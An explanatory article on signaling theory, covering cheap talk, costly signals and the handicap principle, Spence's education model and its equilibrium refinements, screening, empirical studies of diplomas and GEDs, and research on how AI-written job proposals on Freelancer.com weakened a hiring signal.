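# Costly signaling, the handicap principle and credible messages

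## What is a signal, and why are mere claims often not believed?

Signaling theory is the study of how one party can learn something that only another party knows, when the other may have a reason to misstate it. Economists, biologists and political scientists apply it to job applications, birds' plumage and military threats. Much of it concerns the costly signal, an act or display that an observer can believe because producing it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the claimed quality or intention. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such signals are credible because of the cost that honest signalers bear or because of the cost that a liar would bear.

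Economists and biologists reached the idea separately in the 1970s. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how schooling could reveal a worker's ability to an employer. Two years later, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that showy traits such as the peacock's train are reliable signals because they burden their owners. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) point out that the mathematical games biologists later used came from economics.

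### Two applicants with the same answer

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, that wants to hire an applicant, Sally, for one of two jobs. One job demands high ability. The other suits someone of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco does not and thinks high and low equally likely. Suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can hardly monitor how well anyone does it, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. In each cell of the table, the first number is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

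| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Rayco asks Sally how able she is. She answers "high" either way, because being believed raises her payoff to 2, from 0 if she is able and from 1 if she is less able. Rayco therefore learns nothing from her answer and still thinks she is equally likely to be able or less able. On average, Rayco would get 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so Sally gets the undemanding job no matter what she says.

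The able Sally suffers most from this. She told the truth, but she and Rayco both got 0. If her "high" had been credible, she would have got 2 and Rayco 1. Rayco need not think badly of her character to ignore her answer, because a less able applicant would have given the same one.

Sally is the sender, the party that knows something and signals it, and Rayco is the receiver, the party that observes the signal and acts. The hidden fact is the sender's type, which is Sally's ability here but could be a chick's hunger or a government's intention in other settings. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) defines a signal as a behavior or bodily trait that serves to influence a receiver by transmitting information. This excludes what biologists call cues, which reveal information inadvertently, such as the rustle a mouse makes in the grass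 near an owl.

Sally's answer is cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used the term for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. All three conditions are necessary, so her answer would not be cheap talk if Rayco could look up a test score or a court would hold her to a promise. The term describes only the sending of a message, and cheap talk can still have large consequences once a receiver acts on it.

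Game theorists work out what a receiver should believe by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the sender nor the receiver can gain by changing strategy alone. The sender's strategy specifies a signal for every type of sender, and the receiver's specifies a response to every signal. Spence described equilibrium from the employer's side, as a set of beliefs that lead to hiring decisions whose results never contradict those beliefs. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it, as happened with Sally and Rayco. In a hybrid equilibrium, some senders lie some of the time, and the signal is partly informative.

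### When words are enough

If a less able Sally found the demanding job so stressful that her payoff from it in the table was 0 instead of 2, she would prefer the undemanding job. Sally would then want Rayco to think her able only if she is. Both types would tell the truth and Rayco would believe them, so the equilibrium would be separating without any costly signal. Farrell and Rabin call the search for a costly signal in such a case a red herring.

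Many real cases fall between these two. The sender wants the receiver to believe something close to the truth but a little more flattering. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* lists job applications, company valuations, dating sites and the begging of chicks. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much words can convey in such cases. Suppose Sally's ability is a number *t*, and she would most like Rayco to think it is *t* + *b*, where both of them know *b*. Rayco then can't rely on precise claims, because Sally will offset any discount it applies. If Rayco takes ten points off whatever she says, she adds ten more.

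Vague claims can be credible. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, *b* is 10, and Sally dislikes an estimate above her ideal as much as one equally far below it. She can say either "under 30" or "over 30". If Rayco believes her, its best estimate is 15 after the first message and 65 after the second. If Sally's ability is 20, she wants Rayco to estimate it at 30. The true message leads to an estimate 15 points too low and the false one to an estimate 35 points too high, so she tells the truth.

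As *b* grows, the dividing line must move down for her to report honestly. It is 10 when *b* is 20 and zero when *b* is 25, at which point her claims convey no information. In Crawford and Sobel's general result, too, the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in, and the most informative equilibrium is better for the receiver when the two parties' preferences are closer.

Shared interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, Rayco is right to ignore her. This "babbling" equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game, even when the parties want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin consider it an absurd prediction for people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe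 that. They also concede that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and that they deliberately made Sally ruthless by having her tell the truth only when it benefits her.

### A test for two types

Where interests conflict too sharply for words, the sender needs an act that a liar would not find worth copying. For two types the condition is short. Let *g* be what a sender gains when the receiver believes the signal. Let *c*(true) be the extra cost of sending it, compared with not sending it, for someone of the right type, and *c*(false) the extra cost for someone of the wrong type. The signal can separate them when

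*c*(false) > *g* > *c*(true).

The left half deters liars, because they would lose more by faking the signal than they would gain. The right half makes the signal worth sending for an honest sender. When only honest senders use the signal, the receiver does best by believing it, so nobody has a reason to change their behavior.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes a laboratory game with payoffs that fit this condition. A sender who persuaded the receiver won 1,200 Hungarian forints. The strong signal cost a low-quality sender 1,500 forints more than the weak one, but cost a high-quality sender only 200 more. A low-quality sender who lied successfully therefore lost 300 forints, while a high-quality sender who persuaded the receiver with the strong signal gained 1,000.

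Expense alone would not have made the strong signal credible. If it had cost both types an extra 1,500, neither would have sent it. If it had cost both an extra 200, both would have sent it to a trusting receiver, who would soon have had no reason to trust it. When both types gain the same amount and pay the same price, no price satisfies the inequality.

Even a signal that passes the test may go unused. In his lecture notes *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor finds both separating and pooling equilibria for the same population of workers with the same schooling costs. In one of the pooling equilibria, nobody goes to school, every worker earns the average wage, and employers observe nothing that would make them revise their beliefs.

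The gain can differ by type as well. Each type's cost must then be compared with that type's own gain, so the signal separates the types if *g*(true) > *c*(true) for the honest sender and *c*(false) > *g*(false) for the liar. In Sally's original table, getting the demanding job instead of the undemanding one is worth 2 to her if she is able and only 1 if she is not. Suppose Rayco attaches a tedious application form to the demanding job, and filling it in costs either type 1.5. The able Sally fills it in, because she ends up with 0.5 instead of 0. The less able Sally would also end up with 0.5 if she filled it in, but she gets 1 if she doesn't. The form therefore separates the two types even though it costs them the same.

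Economists and biologists speak of differential benefit when the right type gains more from being believed, and of differential cost when the signal costs the right type less, as Spence assumed of schooling. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, uses nestlings to show how far the two can diverge. If the main cost of begging is that it attracts predators, that cost may be the same for every chick in the nest, yet a hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one does. Begging may even cost the hungry chick more, because it is weak. Suppose calling costs the hungry chick 6 and food is worth 10 to it, while calling costs the full chick 4 and food is worth 3. The signal still separates them, even though it costs the honest caller more than it would cost the liar. The full chick is deterred because its own cost exceeds its own gain, so comparing the two chicks'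 costs is not enough to tell whether the signal will be honest.

### Signals that are honest most of the time

Suppose Rayco's form were shorter, so that completing it reduced either type's payoff by only 0.6. If Rayco always trusted a completed form, the less able Sally would fill one in, since her gain of 1 exceeds 0.6. But if every such applicant did so, Rayco would stop trusting the form, and then nobody would bother with it. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) trace a similar cycle between a parent and a child who may be needy or healthy. The strategies balance at a hybrid equilibrium.

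Rayco's balance point follows from the table. If 60 of 120 applicants are able, all 60 complete the form, and so do 20 of the others. Three in four completed forms are then truthful, which makes the two jobs worth the same to Rayco, 0.75 each. Rayco gives the demanding job to six in ten of the people who complete the form, so a less able applicant gets 1 on average whether or not they lie. The form is still worth reading despite the lies, because applicants who complete it have a three in four chance of being able, compared with one in two among all applicants.

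### What honest senders pay, what liars would pay, and waste

In this literature, "cost" refers to several quantities, and much of the argument over costly signals comes from confusing them. The equilibrium cost is what honest senders incur when the signaling system is stable. The cost of deception is what a sender of the wrong type would incur by sending the false signal. These two costs can differ by any amount.

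Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. An animal of quality *q* can send any signal up to *q* for free, but any signal above *q* kills it. Receivers treat higher signals better, so every animal signals exactly its true quality, and signaling has no cost at equilibrium. They also prove that smooth, less drastic cost functions can bring the cost of honest signaling arbitrarily close to zero, provided the cost rises steeply enough for signals just above the animal's true quality.

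The forint game shows that the equilibrium cost can be negative. In one version, the experimenters paid a high-quality sender 300 forints for the weak signal and 100 for the strong one. Choosing the strong signal still cost that sender 200 forints relative to the weak one, so the result of the two-type test didn't change, even though the honest sender was paid to signal. In another version, high-quality senders paid 100 forints whichever signal they chose, and low-quality senders paid nothing for either. The honest senders' payment gave the receiver no reason to believe them, because low-quality senders could lie for free.

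Waste is the kind of cost that produces nothing apart from the signal. Zahavi held that the waste itself makes an advertisement reliable. Sally's tedious form is wasteful because the hours she puts into it benefit nobody. If Rayco instead charged a fee that was just as painful to pay, the less able Sally would stay away for the same reason, but nothing would be wasted because Rayco would get the money.

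Chisausky and colleagues defend a version of Zahavi's handicap principle, while Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want biologists to abandon it. Both groups hold that a signal can be credible even if it costs honest senders nothing, and that lying is deterred when it would cost the liar more than it gained. In a separating equilibrium nobody lies, so a researcher who records only the costs that signalers incur will never observe the cost of deception. Lachmann and colleagues therefore advised biologists to measure what it would cost an animal to depart from its honest signal, which usually means making the animal send a different one.

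## How can education that teaches nothing reveal ability?

Employers rarely know how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until well after hiring. But they can see the applicant's schooling, and they have learned from earlier hires how productive people with that much schooling tend to be. Spence showed that schooling could inform employers in this way even if it taught nothing useful. In his model, education does not affect productivity, so any extra pay that educated workers get comes from what employers infer about them.

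### Two groups and one threshold

A less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer, and a productive worker is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a productive one *y*/2, including money, time and the strain of study. Employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce.

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, *y*\*, is worth 2 and that anyone with less is worth 1. Nobody gains by stopping partway to the threshold or going beyond it, so each worker chooses between no education, which pays 1, and exactly *y*\*, which pays 2. After the cost of education, a less productive worker who studies keeps 2 − *y*\*, which is less than 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A productive worker who studies keeps 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the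 two groups, because only the productive workers study.

| Threshold | Less productive worker keeps, if educated | Productive worker keeps, if educated | Who studies, when no education pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Productive workers only |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Productive workers only |
| 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Nobody |

With a threshold of 1.2 or 1.8, every new group of hires confirms what employers believed. With a threshold of 0.8, employers pay 2 for educated workers who turn out to be worth less than that on average. With a threshold of 2.2, no one gets educated, so employers pay everyone 1 and discover that some of them are worth 2.

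The lower limit of 1 comes entirely from the less productive group's costs. If studying became ten times easier for productive workers only, a threshold just above 1 would still separate the groups. The cost to productive workers of reaching it would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.05, and employers would learn just as much. In this model, productive workers bear a cost only because the threshold must be high enough to deter the others.

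A difference in costs is necessary for separation but doesn't guarantee it. Spence gives the example of education available only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to deter the less productive group, and three units cost productive workers 1.5 for a raise of 1, so employers learn nothing about ability from education.

### Who gains from the signal

Without signaling, employers would pay everyone the average productivity. If a share *q* of workers is less productive, the average is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2, or 2 − *q*. Less productive workers always lose from separation, because they get 1 instead of 2 − *q*. Productive workers get 2 but pay *y*\*/2 for their education, so they are also worse off if 2 − *y*\*/2 is less than 2 − *q*, which happens when *y*\* is greater than 2*q*.

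If half of all workers are less productive, the average wage is 1.5, and productive workers gain from signaling only if the threshold is below 2*q*, which is 1. Every threshold that separates the groups is higher than that, so everyone would be better off if signaling were impossible. But a productive worker can't gain by being the only one to skip school, because employers would assume the worker was less productive and pay 1. If 80% of workers are less productive, the average wage is only 1.2, and productive workers gain from signaling as long as the threshold is below 1.6. With Spence's costs, productive workers can gain from signaling only when they are a minority.

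The height of the threshold doesn't affect what employers learn, but a higher threshold makes productive workers spend more on education. Among 100 workers, half of them productive, total output is 150. The productive half spend a total of 30 on education if the threshold is 1.2, and 45 if it is 1.8.

Spence accepted that a signal could have social value by helping to put people in the right jobs. Rayco, in the earlier example, would have produced more if it had known which job suited Sally. In *Spence Revisited*, Perri (2011) worked out when this benefit outweighs the cost of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, an able worker produces 2 in a skilled job and a less able worker produces 1, while either produces 1.25 in an unskilled job. Education again costs the able half as much as it costs the less able. The smallest amount of education that separates the groups is 0.75, which costs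 an able worker 0.375.

If 30% of workers are able, signaling raises average output, net of education costs, from 1.30 to 1.36, because less able workers move to jobs they do better. If 50% are able, signaling lowers average net output from 1.50 to 1.44, but able workers still signal because it raises what they keep after education costs from 1.50 to about 1.63. If 70% are able, they would get 1.70 without signaling, so Perri expects them not to signal.

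### More than two abilities

In *Market Signaling*, Autor (2003) solves a version in which ability varies continuously. A worker of ability θ is worth θ to an employer, the lowest ability is 1, and reaching education level *y* costs *ky*/θ, where *k* scales the cost for everyone. Employers must now set a wage *w*(*y*) for every level of education.

Workers go on studying until one more unit adds as much to their costs as to their wage. This is the first-order condition:

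*w*′(*y*) = *k*/θ.

Employers' expectations must also be correct, so the wage at the education level that type θ chooses, *y*(θ), must equal θ. If ability rises by a small amount, the wage must rise by the same amount, which means that *w*′(*y*) × *y*′(θ) = 1. Replacing *w*′(*y*) with *k*/θ gives *y*′(θ) = θ/*k*. The least able get no education, since it would gain them nothing, and adding up from there gives

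*y*(θ) = (θ² − 1)/2*k* and *w*(*y*) = √(1 + 2*ky*).

If *k* is ½, a worker of ability 1 gets no education, one of ability 2 gets 3 units and one of ability 3 gets 8. The table shows what each worker would keep after paying for each amount of education.

| Education and wage | Ability 1 keeps | Ability 2 keeps | Ability 3 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units, wage 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 3 units, wage 2 | 0.5 | **1.25** | 1.5 |
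| 8 units, wage 3 | −1 | 1 | **1.67** |

Each type does best with the amount of education meant for it, shown in bold. This works because an extra unit of education costs an abler type less than a less able one. Economists call this the single-crossing condition, after a graph of pay against education. On that graph, a curve joining the combinations that a type likes equally well is flatter for the abler type, so curves for two different types cross only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Spence shared that year, relates the condition to James Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax.

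In Autor's solution, a worker of ability θ spends (θ − 1/θ)/2 on education, which does not depend on the cost parameter *k*. If education became twice as expensive for everyone, each worker would get half as much and spend the same amount, and employers would learn just as much about workers' ability.

### Too many equilibria

Spence's two-group model does not determine the education threshold, because employers' belief in a threshold of 1.8 is as self-confirming as a belief in 1.1. The model also has pooling equilibria, in which both groups get the same education. Suppose half of all workers are less productive, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Both groups study, because it costs them at most 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. Employers learn nothing from a requirement that everyone meets, but an applicant who ignored it would be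 worse off. Spence noted that such a prerequisite could persist without serving any function, even if education cost both groups the same.

The economist John Riley argued that competition between employers would favor the lowest separating threshold. If the threshold is 1.8, productive workers keep 1.1. An employer could offer 1.9 to anyone with 1.1 units of education. Productive workers would accept because they would keep 1.35. Less productive workers would keep only 0.8, so they would rather take 1 without studying. The employer would make 0.1 on every hire. Rivals could keep lowering the threshold in this way until it reached 1, where a less productive worker is exactly indifferent between studying and not studying. Economists call the result the Riley outcome. It leaves productive workers with 1.5, the most they can keep in any separating equilibrium.

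According to Perri, Spence had considered this kind of competition but thought firms had little incentive to engage in it. Riley also recognized that experimenting employers might destroy even the cheapest separating equilibrium. Suppose only a quarter of workers are less productive. An employer who offers everyone 1.6, regardless of education, attracts both groups, because productive workers keep only 1.5 in the Riley outcome. The two groups together are worth an average of 1.75 per worker, so the employer makes a profit.

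In-Koo Cho and David Kreps reached the Riley outcome in 1987 by restricting what a receiver may believe about a signal that nobody is expected to send. Their "intuitive criterion" rules out attributing the signal to a type that could not gain from it under any response the receiver might reasonably make. Suppose again that the threshold is 1.8 and an applicant has 1.1 units. A less productive worker would have kept at most 0.9, even if the employer paid 2, and could have had 1 without studying, while a productive worker could have gained. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is productive and pay 2. Once applicants expect this, nobody will study up to 1.8.

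The same reasoning rules out pooling. If a quarter of workers are less productive and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.75. By this argument, an applicant with 0.4 units of education can't be one of the less productive workers, because such a worker would keep at most 1.6. A productive worker would keep 1.8 if the employer believed the signal, so productive workers start to study and pooling ends.

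George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite objected in 1993 that less productive workers would not keep earning 1.75 without studying. Once productive workers studied, employers would recognize those who didn't as less productive and pay them 1. The less productive would then study too, since a wage of 2 minus the 0.4 cost of studying is better than 1. To distinguish themselves, productive workers would have to study up to the Riley level of 1, which would leave them with 1.5, less than the 1.75 they had at first. The three economists proposed an alternative rule, undefeated equilibrium, under which a pool without education survives if productive workers prefer it to the Riley outcome. With Spence's numbers, that happens when more than half of all workers are productive.

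Their objection seems right wherever workers can foresee how employers will treat those left behind. It also removes an odd feature of the Riley outcome that *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) describes as a discontinuity. Nobody needs to signal if every worker is productive, but if one in a hundred is not, the other 99 must each give up 0.5 to distinguish themselves, even though the average wage without signaling would be 1.99.

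Kurlat and Scheuer address this by giving employers some information of their own, from interviews, tests or trial periods. In one version, employers never reject a productive worker but sometimes mistake a less productive one for productive. Employers who make few such mistakes can profitably hire uneducated workers, so some productive workers skip the education. The fully separating equilibrium with the least education is still possible, because if all productive workers get educated, even a skilled recruiter can find none among the uneducated. Kurlat and Scheuer show that everyone does at least as well in an equilibrium with less signaling, but a market can get stuck in one with more.

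### When the uninformed side moves first

Riley's experimenting employer comes close to what economists now call screening. In screening, the uninformed party moves first by offering a menu of terms, and the informed party reveals its type by choosing from it. In signaling, the informed party moves first. The word "screening" once had a broader meaning, and Stiglitz, in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, applied it to any identification of quality and counted egg sorters as screening devices.

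The standard example of screening comes from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, who in 1976 studied insurers that can't observe how risky each customer is. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the model, insurers offer full coverage at a high premium and partial coverage at a lower premium with a deductible, the part of any loss that the customer pays. The deductible is just large enough that high-risk customers choose full coverage. Low-risk customers choose partial coverage because they are less likely to suffer a loss, and the risk they keep serves the same purpose as the productive worker's schooling.

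A single policy for everyone can't last in this model, because a rival could offer one that only the low-risk customers would prefer. If an equilibrium exists, it separates the two groups with the smallest deductible that deters high-risk customers from taking the low-risk policy. This is the counterpart of the Riley outcome.

Moving first helps employers, the uninformed side, because they decide in advance how to treat an unusual choice. A worker who stops at 1.1 units of education when employers expect 1.8 has to guess how they will interpret that choice, unless an employer has already advertised a job for people with 1.1 units. Kurlat and Scheuer note that the distinction between signaling and screening disappears if there is a market for every combination of wage and education.

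### How a market might get there

Equilibrium arguments identify arrangements that could last, but they don't show whether people would ever reach them. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, put Spence's numbers into two simple models of how large populations change. In one, the replicator dynamic, workers and employers imitate those who are doing better. In the other, the best response dynamic, a few of them at a time switch to whatever has the highest payoff at that moment. To make the problem manageable, Wagner let workers choose between no education and one fixed amount. Employers could pay everyone the average, or pay 2 to the educated and 1 to the rest.

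When the fixed amount was between 1 and 2, both models could end in separation or in a pool without education. With equal numbers of productive and less productive workers, only a small share of randomly chosen starting points led to separation.

When the amount is below 1, it is too small to deter less productive workers, and a hybrid equilibrium replaces separation. As with Rayco's shorter form, all the productive workers use the signal and some of the others bluff. If the two groups are the same size, half of the less productive workers study. A population near this mixture settles into it under the best response dynamic, but circles around it indefinitely under imitation.

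More starting points led to the hybrid, or to cycles around it, than to separation. This remained true when Wagner let workers choose between a smaller amount of education, which some could use to bluff, and a larger amount that would deter all bluffing. Most starting points led to outcomes in which education conveyed only partial information or none. Wagner considers the hybrid a more realistic picture of the job market because some highly educated people are not especially productive workers.

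How rare separation is depends on the assumptions about how people learn. Wagner reports that in a 2001 study of agents with limited memories, Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth found that whenever separation was possible, the market would in the long run spend almost all its time at the Riley outcome. A random starting point also represents a real labor market poorly, because a real market has a history. In all the models, a market that separates is most likely to do so at the lowest threshold that makes separation possible.

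### What Spence claimed about real schools

Spence assumed that schools teach nothing only to isolate the signal, and wrote that education could raise productivity and still act as a signal. If it raised productivity enough relative to its cost, however, everyone would get a great deal of it, and it might stop distinguishing anyone. His argument requires students to notice that education pays, but not to think of themselves as signaling. He limited it to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and saw the cost of the signal as a substitute for that reputation.

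He also separated signals, which applicants can change, from what he called indices, such as age, race or sex, which they can't. (Biologists use "index" for a signal that a physical constraint ties to the quality itself.) An index can affect pay even if it has no connection with ability. Suppose men and women have the same mix of abilities and the same costs of education, but employers judge each sex by its own past hires. The threshold could then settle at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. After education costs, a productive man would keep 1.45 and a productive woman 1.05, even though no employer was prejudiced and every employer's beliefs were accurate.

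Spence offered this as a logical possibility and did not estimate how often it occurs. The kind of competition Riley described would work against it, since an employer could profit by accepting women with 1.1 units of education. But some employer would have to try this without any evidence from existing hires that it would be profitable.

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, considered a related unfairness to talented people who find school unusually costly for reasons unrelated to their talent, such as their family's income. They get less schooling than they would if employers could see their ability, and employers then pay them like the average person who stopped at the same point, so their losses can be large.

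The same paper explains why wages and diplomas alone can't show how much of education's payoff comes from signaling. Suppose people without schooling earn 1 and people with schooling earn 2. The difference could be pure signaling. But schooling could also double anyone's productivity, as in the human capital model, or productivity could depend entirely on the job, with employers using schooling to ration the good jobs. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what the unschooled group would produce with schooling, or in the other group's jobs. If signaling is the whole explanation, they would still produce 1. If schooling makes people productive, they would produce 2 with it. In a stable market they don't get the schooling, so nobody observes the answer. Spence thought that real labor markets probably combine all three effects, and economists have since tried to isolate signaling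 by comparing people of similar ability who happened to receive different credentials.

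## Do employers rely on signals, and what happens when AI makes them cheap?

Signaling and learning would both raise graduates' pay, so to distinguish them, researchers look for people with the same skills but different credentials, or people who got extra schooling without choosing it.

### Diplomas and pass marks

A high school diploma is useful for testing whether employers rely on signals because it is "essentially a piece of paper," as Clark and Martorell write in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014), and can't by itself make anyone more productive. In Florida and Texas, students had to pass a standardized exit exam to get one. Clark and Martorell compared the earnings of students who barely passed with those of students who barely failed. The two groups should be about equally productive, so if those with diplomas earned more, employers must have been paying for what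 they inferred from the diploma.

Clark (2010), in *School qualifications*, describes the premium employers paid for the diploma itself as small at best, based on earnings over the six years after high school. In an early version of the research, Martorell and Clark (2010) ruled out a premium of 8% in either state, and one above 5 or 6% when they combined the two. A 5% premium would still matter to a worker, but these limits are lower than the raw earnings gap between people with and without diplomas, and lower than earlier estimates that adjusted for other differences between the groups.

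A similar comparison for dropouts gave a very different result. In the United States, dropouts can take the General Educational Development (GED) tests to earn a credential equivalent to a diploma. States had different pass marks, so the same score could earn the credential in one state but not in another. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) used these differences in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED* and found that the credential raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19%. They found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts. According to Brown University, the study covered 80,000 people five years after they took the tests.

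In *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, Lofstrom and Tyler (2008) compared Texas dropouts who earned the GED before the state raised its pass mark in 1997 with others who got the same scores afterwards and failed. They found no sign that the credential raised earnings. They suspect this was because Texas had long had a low pass mark, so employers there may have learned not to expect much of people who passed.

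### Extra schooling that employers may not recognize as compulsory

In *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022) used differences in compulsory schooling laws between Norwegian municipalities to study years of schooling instead of certificates. Suppose a law makes a pupil stay an extra year. An employer who doesn't know about the law will assume the pupil chose to stay, and will pay both for what the pupil learned and for the ability that such a choice usually indicates. An employer who knows about the law will pay only for what the pupil learned. The difference between the two wages is the value of the signal.

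Aryal and colleagues assumed that the laws were hidden from employers in outlying municipalities and visible to employers in central ones. They estimated that a year of schooling raised a worker's earnings by 7.9%, and they attributed 70% of that increase to higher productivity and 30% to signaling.

The split also depends on how fast employers learn. An employer who has watched someone work for years no longer needs the school record to judge them. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much of education is signaling?* (2019), even a hidden law therefore shows only the effect on productivity for experienced workers. The faster employers learn, the sooner the premium for the signal disappears, and the smaller its share of a worker's lifetime return from school.

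These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Any employer can see that a student who failed the exit exam still completed twelve years of school, so the diploma studies measure only what the certificate adds to that. A GED holder competes with other dropouts, who may have little else to show. This could explain why the GED was worth more than the diploma, but not why it was worth so much only to white dropouts. The Norwegian estimate covers a whole year of school but relies on an assumption about which employers knew the law.

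None of these studies tested the part of Spence's theory that concerns cost. They suggest that employers sometimes pay for what a credential implies about its holder, but they don't show that the credential is informative because it would cost a less able person more to get. Testing that would require a change in the cost of the signal itself, and the cost of job applications changed in late 2022.

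### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a brief written proposal. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that an employer may get around 60 applications within minutes. Before large language models, a proposal tailored to the job showed that its writer had at least read the posting. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, freelancers have been able to produce a tailored proposal in seconds, and in April 2023 the platform added a button that writes one for them.

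In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, each worth 0 to 2 points. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the job, and four concerned general qualities, such as correct English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a sample of proposals, the model's grades differed from those of human graders no more than the humans' grades differed from one another.

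They then estimated how much employers would pay for a better score. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers were paying for the tailoring, since the general qualities had no statistically detectable value to them, even though those also took effort to produce.

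Among hired freelancers, each extra point on the score also predicted a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Effort, which Galdin and Silbert measured as the time between opening the job posting and submitting the application, explained much of this link. The same freelancer usually wrote a better-tailored application when they spent longer on it, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to do the job well.

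The average application took only about a minute and a half, although freelancers had to submit many because each job attracted more than two dozen other applicants. Employers found these proposals informative even though good freelancers did not have to sacrifice much to write them.

After ChatGPT's release, the value of a score one standard deviation higher fell to $14.85. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among freelancers who used the tool, those who spent more time on an application got lower scores. The score no longer predicted five-star work. Time spent on the application still predicted it almost as well as before, but employers could not see how much time a freelancer had spent.

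Proposal scores varied more than before ChatGPT, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But they could no longer use that difference to judge who had made an effort.

### Who gets the job when proposals reveal nothing

Galdin and Silbert modeled the freelance market before ChatGPT, in which abler freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals to see how losing that signal would affect hiring. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

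Part of the shift came from price. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs of doing a job, perhaps because they had better uses for their time, so they lost out when employers had little except bids to judge them by. Able but expensive freelancers lost the most, and employers hired them 24% less often. The average wage fell by 5%. Employers as a group were no worse off, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Freelancers' total gains from the market fell by 4%.

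These figures describe a hypothetical market in which proposals are worthless. In the real market, by 2024, employers still valued a better proposal at more than half of what they had paid before. The title of Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* somewhat overstates this evidence.

### When a cheaper signal still works

A signal can remain informative even when it takes less time to produce. Suppose a tailored letter takes an able applicant 2 minutes and a less able one 10, and the better chance of a job is worth 5 minutes of either's time. Only the able applicant writes one. If software cuts both times to a few seconds, both applicants send tailored letters and the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart. But if it cuts the able applicant's time to 1 minute and the other's to 6, still only the able applicant writes one, even though the average time needed has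 fallen from 6 minutes to 3.5.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turned this into a general condition. In their model, the quality *s* of a pitch is

*s* = *a* + *e* + *b* + *ε*,

where *a* is the sender's effort, *e* is expertise, *b* is the boost that AI gives this particular sender and *ε* is luck. Without AI, *b* is zero. Effort costs the sender *a*²/2, so an expert can reach any given quality more cheaply than a novice can. The receiver sees only *s* and pays the sender in proportion to the expertise it suggests. An extra unit of quality therefore earns everyone the same reward, and everyone makes the same effort. Pitches differ only because of expertise, AI and luck.

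The receiver's average squared error in judging expertise is (1 − ρ²) × Var(*e*), where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. With AI, the model implies that

ρ² = (Var(*e*) + Cov(*e*, *b*))² / [Var(*e*) × (Var(*e*) + Var(*b*) + 2Cov(*e*, *b*) + Var(*ε*))].

The covariance, Cov(*e*, *b*), is positive if AI helps experts more than novices and negative if it helps novices more. In the table, expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and the boost has a variance of 2 where it differs between senders. A receiver who knew nothing about the sender would have an error of 1.

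| What AI does | Covariance | Receiver's error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 |
| Helps everyone equally | 0 | 0.50 |
| Helps some more than others, regardless of expertise | 0 | 0.75 |
| Helps novices more | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| Helps novices much more | −1 | 1.00 |
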